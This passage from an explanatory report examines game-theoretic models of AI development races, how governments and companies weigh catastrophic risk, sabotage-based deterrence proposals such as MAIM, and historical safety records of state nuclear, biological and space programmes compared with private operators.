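Stopping first is less attractive when the rival is slow to notice, because the firm that stops falls behind in the meantime. Another of their examples shows how much delay the firms could tolerate. If one unit of time is a year, a race leads to disaster after one year on average, and the firms discount the future at 10% a year. Stopping together is worth ten years of current profit to each firm, while racing forever is worth about 1.2 years. Stopping first is worthwhile as long as the rival takes less than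 15 years on average to notice, because even a roughly 6% chance that it notices before disaster is enough to justify the risk. If the hazard rate of disaster during a race is 0.6 a year instead of 1, the limit falls to 7 years.

When news takes longer than the limit, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster, although they may still manage to stop. When news is faster, they always stop eventually, but each would like the other to stop first, so they overshoot the safe stopping point. The overshoot shrinks as news gets faster.

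These limits are far looser than the 13-month limit in the simple repeated game because both firms know that racing is disastrous. Governments that disagreed about the danger could not rely on the looser limits.

#### What if a rival might never stop?

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops. If the firms have very little trust in each other's rationality, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. With somewhat more trust, they may stop together or race forever. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

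Faster news does not always help, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped has a reason to wait and see, and if both wait, neither stops. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The firms can still agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, but not if it takes between 7 months and 2.3 years. Below 7 months, stopping becomes possible again because the risk of going first and waiting for the rival to respond is low enough. Improvements in monitoring could therefore make matters worse at first and help only once they were large.

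The number of developers also matters for trust. The most advanced developer determines the risk, so one developer that never stops is enough to keep the danger growing. If governments and companies are equally reliable, twelve companies are more likely than two governments to include such a developer. But two governments that deeply distrust each other may still be worse off than a few companies whose leaders know one another.

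For danger to make firms stop, stopping also has to reduce it. Fudenberg and Koh consider a variation where the risk from existing technology remains after the race ends. A severe but constant danger then gives firms no reason to stop, because they face it either way. Raising the danger equally at every level of technology even prolongs the race, because firms that will probably suffer a disaster have less left to lose.

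### Keeping pace with safety research

Developers can pause and start again, which makes both retaliation and forgiveness possible. A second model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets each of two firms choose any speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. The firms face a risk of disaster only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. They can race at full speed or "pace" by advancing together with safety research, which carries no risk.

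Under one set of the paper's parameters, with a decade as the unit of time, a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 20% a year, and its rival's lowers it by 10%. Safety research advances at half of full speed, so racing together instead of pacing adds 5 percentage points to each firm's annual profit growth, half the difference between 20 and 10. If the hazard of racing is below 5% a year, both firms find the race worth the risk, and permanent pacing cannot last. A firm that races alone gains 10 percentage points. If the hazard is above 10% a year, even this gain is too small to justify the risk, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between 5% and 10%, the firms may pace or race, depending on what each expects of the other.

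Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm's work stays hidden until it deploys the result. This lets a firm race in secret and keep its lead even after its rival finds out and starts racing too. For hazards between 5% and 10%, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Applying their formula to a constant hazard, with a discount rate of 30% a year, gives the following limits.

| Hazard of racing | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
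|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Pacing cannot last |
| 6% a year | 10 months |
| 9% a year | 6 years |
| 10% a year or more | No limit |

A greater danger thus makes a secret race much less tempting. More intense rivalry can help too. If a rival's progress lowers a firm's profit by 15% a year instead of 10%, the limit at a 6% hazard rises from 10 months to a little over two years, because the open race that follows discovery is a harsher punishment. For this reason, two hostile governments could keep an agreement, as long as each believed the other would respond.

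In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a secret lead brings extra profit but never ends the contest, so a cheat always has to fear retaliation, unlike in a race that one act of cheating could win for good. They also assume that hidden technology brings neither profit nor danger until a firm deploys it. That is doubtful for companies that use their best systems internally to speed up research, and more so for a secret military project, which could be useful and dangerous long before anyone outside knew about it.

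### Does more openness make rivals more careful?

Faster detection makes an agreement easier to enforce, but the information inspectors reveal can also change how rivals behave if there is no agreement or an existing one breaks down. Emery-Xu and colleagues study this in a one-time race between two states. They add luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model, so the better-performing state does not always win.

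If capabilities are public, a state that is far ahead can be careful without much risk of being overtaken, and one that is far behind has little to gain from cutting safety. But two nearly equal states may both cut safety sharply, as in the earlier model. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive a small lead is.

In the paper's main example, enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44. The race is safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, until the measure of decisiveness reaches about 6. At that value, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time. In more decisive races, public information is more dangerous. A race in which states don't know even their own capabilities is always at least as safe as one in which they know only their own, though real governments are rarely so ignorant.

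Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with historical cases. They interpret the Space Race as a race between close rivals with public information. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which had given its own satellite programme low priority, launched a satellite four months later. They use the missile race as an example of a state that wrongly believed it was far behind because information was private. These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because the researchers chose one case to illustrate each combination of information and capability gap.

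What inspectors disclose may therefore matter for two governments in a highly decisive race. Cheating would come to light sooner if inspectors reported whether both sides were obeying a limit. But revealing that their most advanced systems are almost equal could make both governments hurry if the agreement later failed.

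## Do governments and companies stand to gain and lose different things?

In the models above, two governments race more safely than a dozen companies unless victory matters much more to governments. Victory may well matter that much more to them, but they also have more to lose. A company seeks profit and can lose at most its own value. A government seeks security and power, and is to some degree responsible for the lives of its population. Governments can also fight with armies and intelligence services, while companies mostly compete by cutting prices, hiring each other's staff and going to court.

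### How much of a disaster would each racer count?

Suppose an AI disaster kills 1% of the world's population, or about 83 million people. At $10 million per life, which is close to the figures US regulators have used to judge safety rules, the loss is $830 trillion. Suppose also that each government counts only deaths in its own population, and a company counts only its own value. China has about 17% of the world's people and the United States about 4.2%. A leading AI company might be worth $2 trillion, roughly the valuation Anthropic seeks in its prospectus.

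| Racer | Loss it counts if one person in 100 dies | Share of the world's loss | Share if everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | $141 trillion | 17% | 17% |
| US government | $35 trillion | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| One company | $2 trillion | 0.24% | 0.0024% |

The company's share of the loss shrinks as the disaster grows, because it cannot lose more than $2 trillion however many people die, while a government's share stays the same. Twelve such companies would together count 2.9% of the smaller disaster as their own loss, compared with 21% for the two governments.

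The example leaves out the prize, which also affects how much risk a racer will accept. Suppose hurrying raises a racer's chance of winning by one percentage point. If the prize is worth $6 trillion to the company, hurrying is worth $60 billion on average, so the company would accept up to 3 percentage points of extra risk of the smaller disaster. The US government would accept the same risk only if victory were worth about $105 trillion, or more than three years of US economic output. No market is worth that much, but a government that believes its survival is at stake might value victory even more.

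The example also leaves out the personal interests of the people who run companies and governments. A company's executives could die in the disaster too, which gives them a reason to be careful beyond the company's financial losses. A dictator may care more about staying in power than about the population, and an elected leader may consider only what happens before the next election.

### Why a government might race harder

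A company that loses a race can often survive by selling something else, and its owners can buy shares in the winner. A government may fear that a rival's victory would be permanent. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers a Chinese superintelligence equally bad whether or not China keeps control of it, which is the highest possible level of enmity in the earlier models. The United States therefore goes ahead, accepting a 10% risk to all of humanity because it sees a 20% risk to itself.

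In this example, the United States would hold back if it thought the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10%. But rival governments have little reason to believe each other's assurances, because no court could hold a state to its promises once it had overwhelming power. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, but doubts that it would want to accept that limit. Suspicion can also create the race that each side fears. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a state that races may persuade its rival that restraint is hopeless.

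Governments may also race for prestige. The United States spent about $25 billion to land people on the Moon before the Soviet Union could, although it expected little direct military or commercial return. Prestige can also make it harder for a government to stop racing. Delaney notes that a government that backs down under a rival's threats may look weak, even if backing down is in its interest. Company founders can care just as much about prestige, but they usually have less money to spend on it.

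### Why a government might race less hard

A government's wider responsibility should make it more careful, at least if its population can punish it for recklessness. Delaney thinks that dominating the world is not a key priority for the American public, but that avoiding a nuclear war is, or would be if people thought about it more. A company answers to its customers and shareholders, most of whom would bear only a small part of any harm it caused.

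Governments can also wait longer for the benefits of AI. They do not have to repay investors, and a state programme will not go bankrupt if it pauses for a year. A company that has raised money by promising rapid growth may not survive such a pause. But patience alone would not slow the race much. In Gan's formula, two racers accept a month's delay if it avoids at least 5.0% of hazard. If they did not mind waiting at all, the threshold would fall only to 4.5%, because most of the pressure comes from the fear of losing to the other racer.

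In 2025, governments seemed to be racing less hard than companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, and that researchers still moved between countries. They concluded that no race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at every kind of thinking, had begun. But governments that invest little may not expect AI to be decisive. Tomasik's hope for moratoria depends on governments taking powerful AI seriously, which would also make them more afraid of losing.

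### Sabotage and preventive war

A government that is losing the race can attack the one that is winning. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could build superintelligence without a serious risk of war with a nuclear-armed rival in only three situations. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the state would have had no reason to race against it. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or the rival might think it could still win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety. Spies who stole the work would let the rival keep up, so the leading state would gain little, but preventing theft would give the rival more reason to attack.

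This argument assumes that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to destroy almost every weapon at once, using a plan it could never test in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect their controls from outside networks. If Fearon is right, a state that falls behind in AI can still deter an invasion and does not need to start a war.

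It might start one anyway if its leaders believed otherwise. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect from the technology, whether or not they are right. Sarah Kreps concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer, since it would shorten the period in which states guess about each other's progress. Miles Brundage replies that speed is dangerous because it makes developers cut corners. Kreps's argument also assumes that the race is open, but a government that fears an attack has good reason to hide its progress.

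Iran has already struck data centres, though not because of a race to build AI. On 1 March 2026, its drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted for its supposed role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. The US military does some of its work on Amazon's servers, including some intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's Claude model.

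Private ownership therefore did not protect the data centres, and an AI company that sells to armed forces could become a target in the same way.

### Can the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of attack could slow the race. They call the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja defend it against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

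One argument is that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop weapons its rivals could not match. The rivals could not trust it to leave them alone, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Advanced AI is easy to sabotage because it needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide underground, its supply chains are fragile, and most companies have weak security. A state that understands this should expect any attempt to dominate the world through AI to fail, and so should not try.

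Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to make these threats more predictable. States would tell each other which activities they consider intolerable, such as handing AI research over entirely to AI systems. They would begin with mild sabotage to give the other side a chance to back down, and would gradually agree to inspections. MAIM also involves building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

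Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

| Claim | Probability if the claims above it are true |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay US development by at least six months | 60% |
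| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that deterrence works. The same estimates give a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That could lead to war, or the United States could continue its work in better-protected data centres. These are one analyst's guesses, but if they are right, deterrence could fail dangerously about two-thirds as often as it succeeds.

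#### What could go wrong

The threat works only if each government knows what the other is building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that counting chips and data centres is not enough, because better algorithms can also bring sudden progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less computing power than its American competitors, and senior US officials said it had surprised them. A government could miss a breakthrough this way, or it could attack a data centre that only runs ordinary services. If each side expects the other to attack first, both have a reason to attack early.

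China would find a single American state project easier to follow than at least a dozen private laboratories. Katzke and Futerman point out that a single project would also be easier to destroy in one attack.

Sabotage may also do too little damage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If someone corrupts an AI model's training, its developers can return to a saved copy. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued at a slower pace. To stop a determined state, a rival might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would bring the two sides closer to war.

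MIRI also argues that the inspection plan is circular. States are supposed to gain access to each other's laboratories by threatening sabotage, but without that access they cannot tell when sabotage is justified. MIRI would set limits much earlier, on the production of advanced chips or on large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can observe more easily.

In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, argue that the threat of attack gives a state little reason to stop, because it loses its programme whether it gives up the work or a rival destroys it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can still help by making the most dangerous methods more likely to provoke an attack, and by forcing a reckless state to spend money on defences. They also argue that the danger of a mistaken attack comes from the race and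 would exist without MAIM.

The reply about mistaken attacks is only partly convincing. Governments may well consider sabotage regardless of what anyone recommends, but a doctrine that treats it as legitimate could make them more willing to try it. MAIM also requires data centres to stay vulnerable. Delaney suggests that supporters of deterrence should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see into each other's projects. Weaker security would also help spies and criminals steal dangerous models.

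Even successful deterrence might not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips to reduce the need for large data centres, leaving saboteurs with fewer obvious targets. They still think deterrence deserves study, because it could give researchers time to make AI safer and governments time to negotiate.

Other researchers want to make losing the race less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise suggests mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Another RAND publication argues that firms or countries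 that lose the race to advanced AI could later pull ahead if they cope better with the disruption it causes. A government that believed this would have less reason to hurry or to attack the leader.

### Is the race worth winning?

Katzke and Futerman argue that states should prefer mutual restraint to victory. In the payoffs they assign, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state does better by holding back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same, so even poor monitoring could be enough to make restraint worthwhile.

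But these numbers make defeat only slightly worse than a race between both states. Katzke and Futerman assume that states fear being at a rival's mercy as much as anything. If defeat is worth −10 instead of 0, a state needs to be 58% sure of its rival's restraint. If a race between both states is also worth −5, because it could end in defeat or disaster, the threshold falls to 38%. Restraint can still be rational, but it needs much better monitoring than it would with the original numbers.

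Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only the other races. They then lower the value of both racing from 2 to 1, because haste increases several risks, including war, misuse and loss of control. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead in AI may not bring dominance. Rivals can copy or steal a leading model, and most AI companies cannot keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.

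These changes are not enough to make restraint the better choice. If the rival holds back, a state now gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will race. To avoid this conclusion, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, and that cooperation brings its own benefits, such as shared safety research. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

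Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that winning a race to AGI has no value. He calls it a "suicide race" because he expects developers to build AGI before they learn to control it, so both sides lose whichever finishes first. In an ordinary arms race, the winner at least ends up better off than the loser. Tegmark proposes that each country allow AI tools that meet its safety standards and ban AGI until its developers can show that they can control it. He thinks countries would do this out of self-interest, just as they already regulate medicines and aircraft.

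Tegmark's conclusion follows if loss of control is nearly certain, but if it is only a serious possibility, some governments might gamble on racing. A commenter on the post thought the central question was whether loss of control is more likely, or worse, than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who sees a 10% chance of losing control and a 50% chance of permanent authoritarian rule may want to race even while accepting most of Tegmark's warnings.

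#### The case for a democratic lead

Anthropic makes the opposite case in *2028* (2026), arguing that democracies must stay ahead of China. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that limit. It could also give the leading country better weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic wants the United States to tighten its controls on chips and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. It thinks these steps could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

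Anthropic also argues that this lead can make AI safer. When American and Chinese developers are level, it says, companies feel pressure to release models without proper tests, and governments hesitate to regulate. It argues that a large lead would relieve this pressure and give the United States more influence in safety negotiations with China. The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues gives this some support, since a state that is far ahead can be careful without much risk of losing. A country can also gain a lead by slowing its rival, without hurrying its own developers.

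This argument has two problems on its own terms. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, but the prospect of an advantage that large might lead China to attack before the United States achieved it. Anthropic could reply that the competition has no finish line and that no lead would be conclusive. In that case China would have less reason to attack, but the United States would also have less reason to fear falling behind.

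The other problem is that American companies also compete with one another. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, a small number of laboratories lead the field, all of them American. A company that used the lead over China to work more carefully could lose its place to another American company. Anthropic is one of these competitors and would benefit from tighter restrictions on its Chinese rivals. The lead would allow more time for safety only if the American companies agreed to slow down together or their government made them.

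## How safely have governments run dangerous programmes?

Governments have more to lose from a disaster than companies do, which in theory should make them more careful. Their nuclear, biological and space programmes are a way to test this. Each involved a dangerous technology and a feared rival, and governments kept much of the work secret, as they might in a race to build AI.

### Nuclear weapons

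In the summer of 1942, scientists planning the American atomic bomb worried that it might destroy the world by accident. The physicist Edward Teller had noticed that the heat of the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea, which could then spread around the globe. Ord (2022) describes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* how Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, told his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. Further calculations convinced the group, including Teller, that the reaction could not spread. It had seemed possible only because Teller had started from very cautious assumptions.

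Three of the project's scientists set out the reasoning in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* summarises their argument that heated air always loses more energy through radiation than the reactions supply. The scientists still recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* recounts a later interview in which Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

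So a government at war did check for the worst possible accident. But the check needed only a few theorists, and wartime secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from reviewing it. Ord doubts that it was reliable enough. In 1954 scientists at the same laboratory, Los Alamos, predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT. They wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The scientists had spent longer on this calculation than on the one about the atmosphere, and they knew more about fusion by then. Ord suggests that even a secret project could have asked a second team to repeat the work independently and a "red team" to argue against going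 ahead.

The Manhattan Project took less care over dangers to the people living nearby. It made plutonium at Hanford, Washington, in a plant that the chemical company DuPont ran for the government. Used reactor fuel releases much less radioactive iodine if it stands for a few months before processing, because half the remaining iodine decays every eight days. Hanford processed its fuel sooner to meet wartime schedules, and most of the iodine it ever released escaped in its first three years.

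In December 1949, Hanford deliberately processed fuel that had stood for only 16 days. This secret experiment, known as the "Green Run", was done not out of haste but apparently to help the Air Force learn how to detect Soviet plants. About 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine drifted over farms and towns, compared with fewer than 30 from the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A later study of about 3,400 people who had lived near Hanford as children found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease, but the residents had no say in the risk.

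The Soviet Union was in an even greater hurry because it was behind. Its Mayak plant in the Urals started up in 1948 and soon began dumping radioactive waste into the Techa, a river that supplied about 40 villages with water. The plant later stored its most dangerous waste in tanks. The cooling system of one tank failed, the waste dried out, and on 29 September 1957 the tank exploded, leaving a trail of contamination about 300 kilometres long. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people out of the area, most of them at least eight months after the explosion. Haste explains the dumping in the river, and secrecy added to the harm because people did not know there was a danger to avoid.

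Less than two weeks after the explosion at Mayak, haste and ignorance contributed to a fire in a British reactor at Windscale. Britain had built two reactors there quickly to make plutonium for its own bomb, when its scientists knew little about how graphite stores energy under radiation and can suddenly release it as heat. Operators periodically heated the graphite to release this energy. In October 1957 they did so twice in quick succession, misled by instruments that did not measure the hottest parts of the reactor. Engineers had also thinned the casings of some cartridges to produce more material for a hydrogen bomb. Scientists later estimated that the fire caused about 240 cancers. It could have been worse without the chimney filters, which the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding late in construction and which colleagues had mocked as "Cockcroft's Folly".

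### Biological weapons

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of more than a million people now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and failed to record this in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without it. Alibek heard this secondhand, but if it is right, the leak was caused by ordinary carelessness that could have happened without a race.

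Soviet officials concealed the leak by blaming contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Two local pathologists kept some of their notes and tissue samples. In 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the official story plausible, visited the city. They found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak.

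The government could not admit the cause without admitting that it was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, which had banned such weapons since 1975, so it had a reason to mislead its own doctors as well as foreign governments. A state that secretly broke an AI agreement would have the same reason to hide the cause of an accident.

### Rockets and spacecraft

The space race grew out of the missile race, and its deadliest accident involved a missile. In October 1960 Soviet engineers at Baikonur were preparing the first launch of the R-16, a new intercontinental missile. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, wanted it to fly before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November. When faults appeared, the engineers repaired the missile while it was still fuelled, because draining it would have caused a long delay. Nedelin sat close to the launch pad to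 hurry them. On 24 October the second-stage engine started by mistake, and the fire killed Nedelin and more than 70 others. The main cause was the haste imposed by Nedelin, the official with the most authority to order a delay.

A fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three American astronauts during a rehearsal on the ground on 27 January 1967. NASA, the US space agency, had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, in which many materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not open it against the rising pressure. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel. The agency was working towards President Kennedy's deadline of landing on the Moon before 1970, but its engineers were also overconfident because earlier American capsules had used pure oxygen without a fire.

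In 1961 the trainee cosmonaut Valentin Bondarenko died in a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber, a relevant warning that the Soviet Union kept secret for 25 years. Earlier disclosure might not have changed NASA's mind, since the agency already knew of similar fires in American test chambers.

NASA responded to the Apollo 1 fire much better than it had prepared for one. It stopped crewed flights for 20 months, replaced the hatch and most of the flammable materials, and changed the cabin air for launch. Senators questioned NASA's leaders in public hearings about problems at the company that had built the capsule. The United States still reached the Moon first, so pausing for safety does not necessarily mean losing a race, although it helped that the Soviet lunar programme had serious troubles.

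Governments differed widely in how soon they told the public what had happened.

| Event | Government | Time before official disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Green Run, 1949 | United States | 36 years |
| Mayak explosion, 1957 | Soviet Union | 32 years |
| Windscale fire, 1957 | United Kingdom | Days for the fire, 30 years for the full inquiry report |
| Nedelin disaster, 1960 | Soviet Union | About 29 years |
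| Apollo 1 fire, 1967 | United States | Same day |
| Sverdlovsk leak, 1979 | Soviet Union | 13 years |

The United States ran Apollo as a public demonstration of its ability but kept the Green Run, which was part of a weapons programme, secret. Secrecy therefore depended on the programme as well as the country. A state-led AI race would probably be more like the weapons programmes if governments expected AI to bring military dominance.

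These cases show how state programmes can fail but not how often, since each is famous because something went wrong. They also cannot show that companies would have done better, because companies have never run their own race to build nuclear weapons. To compare the two, we have to look at more ordinary work that both governments and companies do.

### Public and private operators compared

In the United States, public bodies and private firms both run power plants, hospitals and water systems under the same environmental laws. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared how well the two groups obeyed those laws. They studied air pollution using records from 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals between 2000 and 2011. For drinking water, they used records from 4,277 utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, between 2010 and 2013. They adjusted for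 differences such as an operator's size, its previous violations, and local income and poverty.

| Type of violation | Extra violations by public operators | Increase relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air pollution rules during a year | 1 percentage point | 9% |
| Serious breach of air pollution rules during a year | 1 percentage point | 20% |
| Unsafe drinking water or missing treatment | 0.02 a year | 14% |
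| Failure to test water or report results properly | 0.18 a year | 29% |

Regulators were also more lenient with public operators. Among power plants and hospitals that broke the air pollution rules, public ones were about 20% less likely to pay a fine. Differences in other kinds of punishment were smaller and not statistically significant.

The effects are modest, and ownership may not explain all of them, because public operators sometimes have to serve places that private firms avoid. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution instead of only power plants and hospitals, the difference in violations was no longer statistically significant. Most of the public power plants belonged to local governments, which have little in common with a national weapons laboratory. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental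 regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that public ownership by itself makes an operator more careful.

Nuclear power stations are closer to AI in that the worst accident matters far more than the usual ones. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of US commercial reactors to companies that had to compete in wholesale electricity markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014) tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* by comparing the change in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with the change at those they kept. This comparison removes industry-wide trends.

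The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that indicate a malfunction, and fewer serious enforcement actions. Their workers also received less radiation. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare, and Hausman points out that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered problems in this research's data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, they found no significant effect. The safest conclusion is that competition did not make the reactors noticeably more dangerous.

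Most of the sellers were private companies with regulated prices, so this is not a comparison between government and private ownership, even though American writers call the sellers "public utilities". Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, defines the sales as transfers from investor-owned utilities to independent power producers.

Hausman attributes the result to owners' dependence on selling electricity. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, and the safety regulator can close one it considers unsafe, so these owners have a strong reason to maintain their reactors well. Hausman warns that the result might not hold under a weaker regulator. The companies in Tomasik's "Wild West" would compete without such a regulator.

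Evidence from other countries also suggests that private ownership alone does not explain good performance. In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) studied the reliability of nuclear plants in 38 countries and found large improvements after market reforms in the United States and Canada, but little or none elsewhere. French reactors, which belonged to a single national monopoly, were once more reliable than American ones, which earlier researchers attributed to standard designs and the ease of sharing lessons between sites. But between 2009 and 2018, American reactors were available 92% of the time and French reactors 73%. Reliability is only a rough guide to safety, but a national monopoly evidently guarantees neither good nor bad management.

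### Why a government is hard to punish

Konisky and Teodoro argue that the usual penalties work poorly against public bodies. Fining a public agency takes money from the budget for the people the regulator is trying to protect, rather than from shareholders. A regulator can threaten to close a company, but the US Environmental Protection Agency could not realistically close the Navy. Public agencies also have political allies who can change the rules. The government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, lost in court when its Tellico Dam conflicted with environmental law, then obtained an exemption from Congress.

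The same problem affected nuclear safety. Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. After the Windscale fire, Britain created an independent inspectorate for nuclear sites, but the law exempted sites run by the Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale at the time of the fire.

Courts also have fewer ways to intervene. In 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past pollution at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly given up the federal government's immunity. Later that year Congress changed the law to allow such fines for hazardous waste violations. Secrecy can stop a case earlier by keeping evidence from the court. After an Air Force bomber crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. In 1953 the Supreme Court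 allowed the Air Force to withhold its accident report on grounds of national security. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance but gave no details of the secret equipment on board.

Even when nobody goes to court, journalists, rival scientists and insurers can notice dangers that a project's managers have missed or would prefer to ignore. A secret state programme excludes most of these outside critics. Companies keep secrets too, but a government can legally force a company to accept an inspection, while few outsiders can demand entry to a government weapons laboratory.

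### Careful governments and careless companies

Some state programmes have managed extreme danger well. The US Navy has operated nuclear reactors on ships and submarines since the 1950s without a known reactor accident that harmed the public. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme for three decades, personally interviewed officers before they could join it and made the organisation responsible for each reactor throughout its life. The Soviet Navy, which was racing the Americans with similar technology, had several fatal reactor accidents. In 1961 a coolant leak on the submarine K-19 killed eight men within weeks.

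The US Navy also tightened its safety rules after a failure. When the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, which requires written proof that the parts keeping water out of a submarine meet the programme's standards. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. The rivalry with the Soviet Union continued for roughly the programme's first three decades, so a military race does not always prevent careful work. However, a submarine's crew is the first to suffer from a leak, and the Navy could learn from each accident before building the next vessel. An AI system that escapes control might harm people outside the programme first, and might leave its developers no chance to learn from the accident.

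Companies have caused the same kinds of disasters as governments. In 1984, a Union Carbide subsidiary's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The plant's managers had shut down the refrigeration meant to keep the chemical cool. Before the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, the plant's private operator, Tepco, received an internal estimate that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, but put off building defences against one that high.

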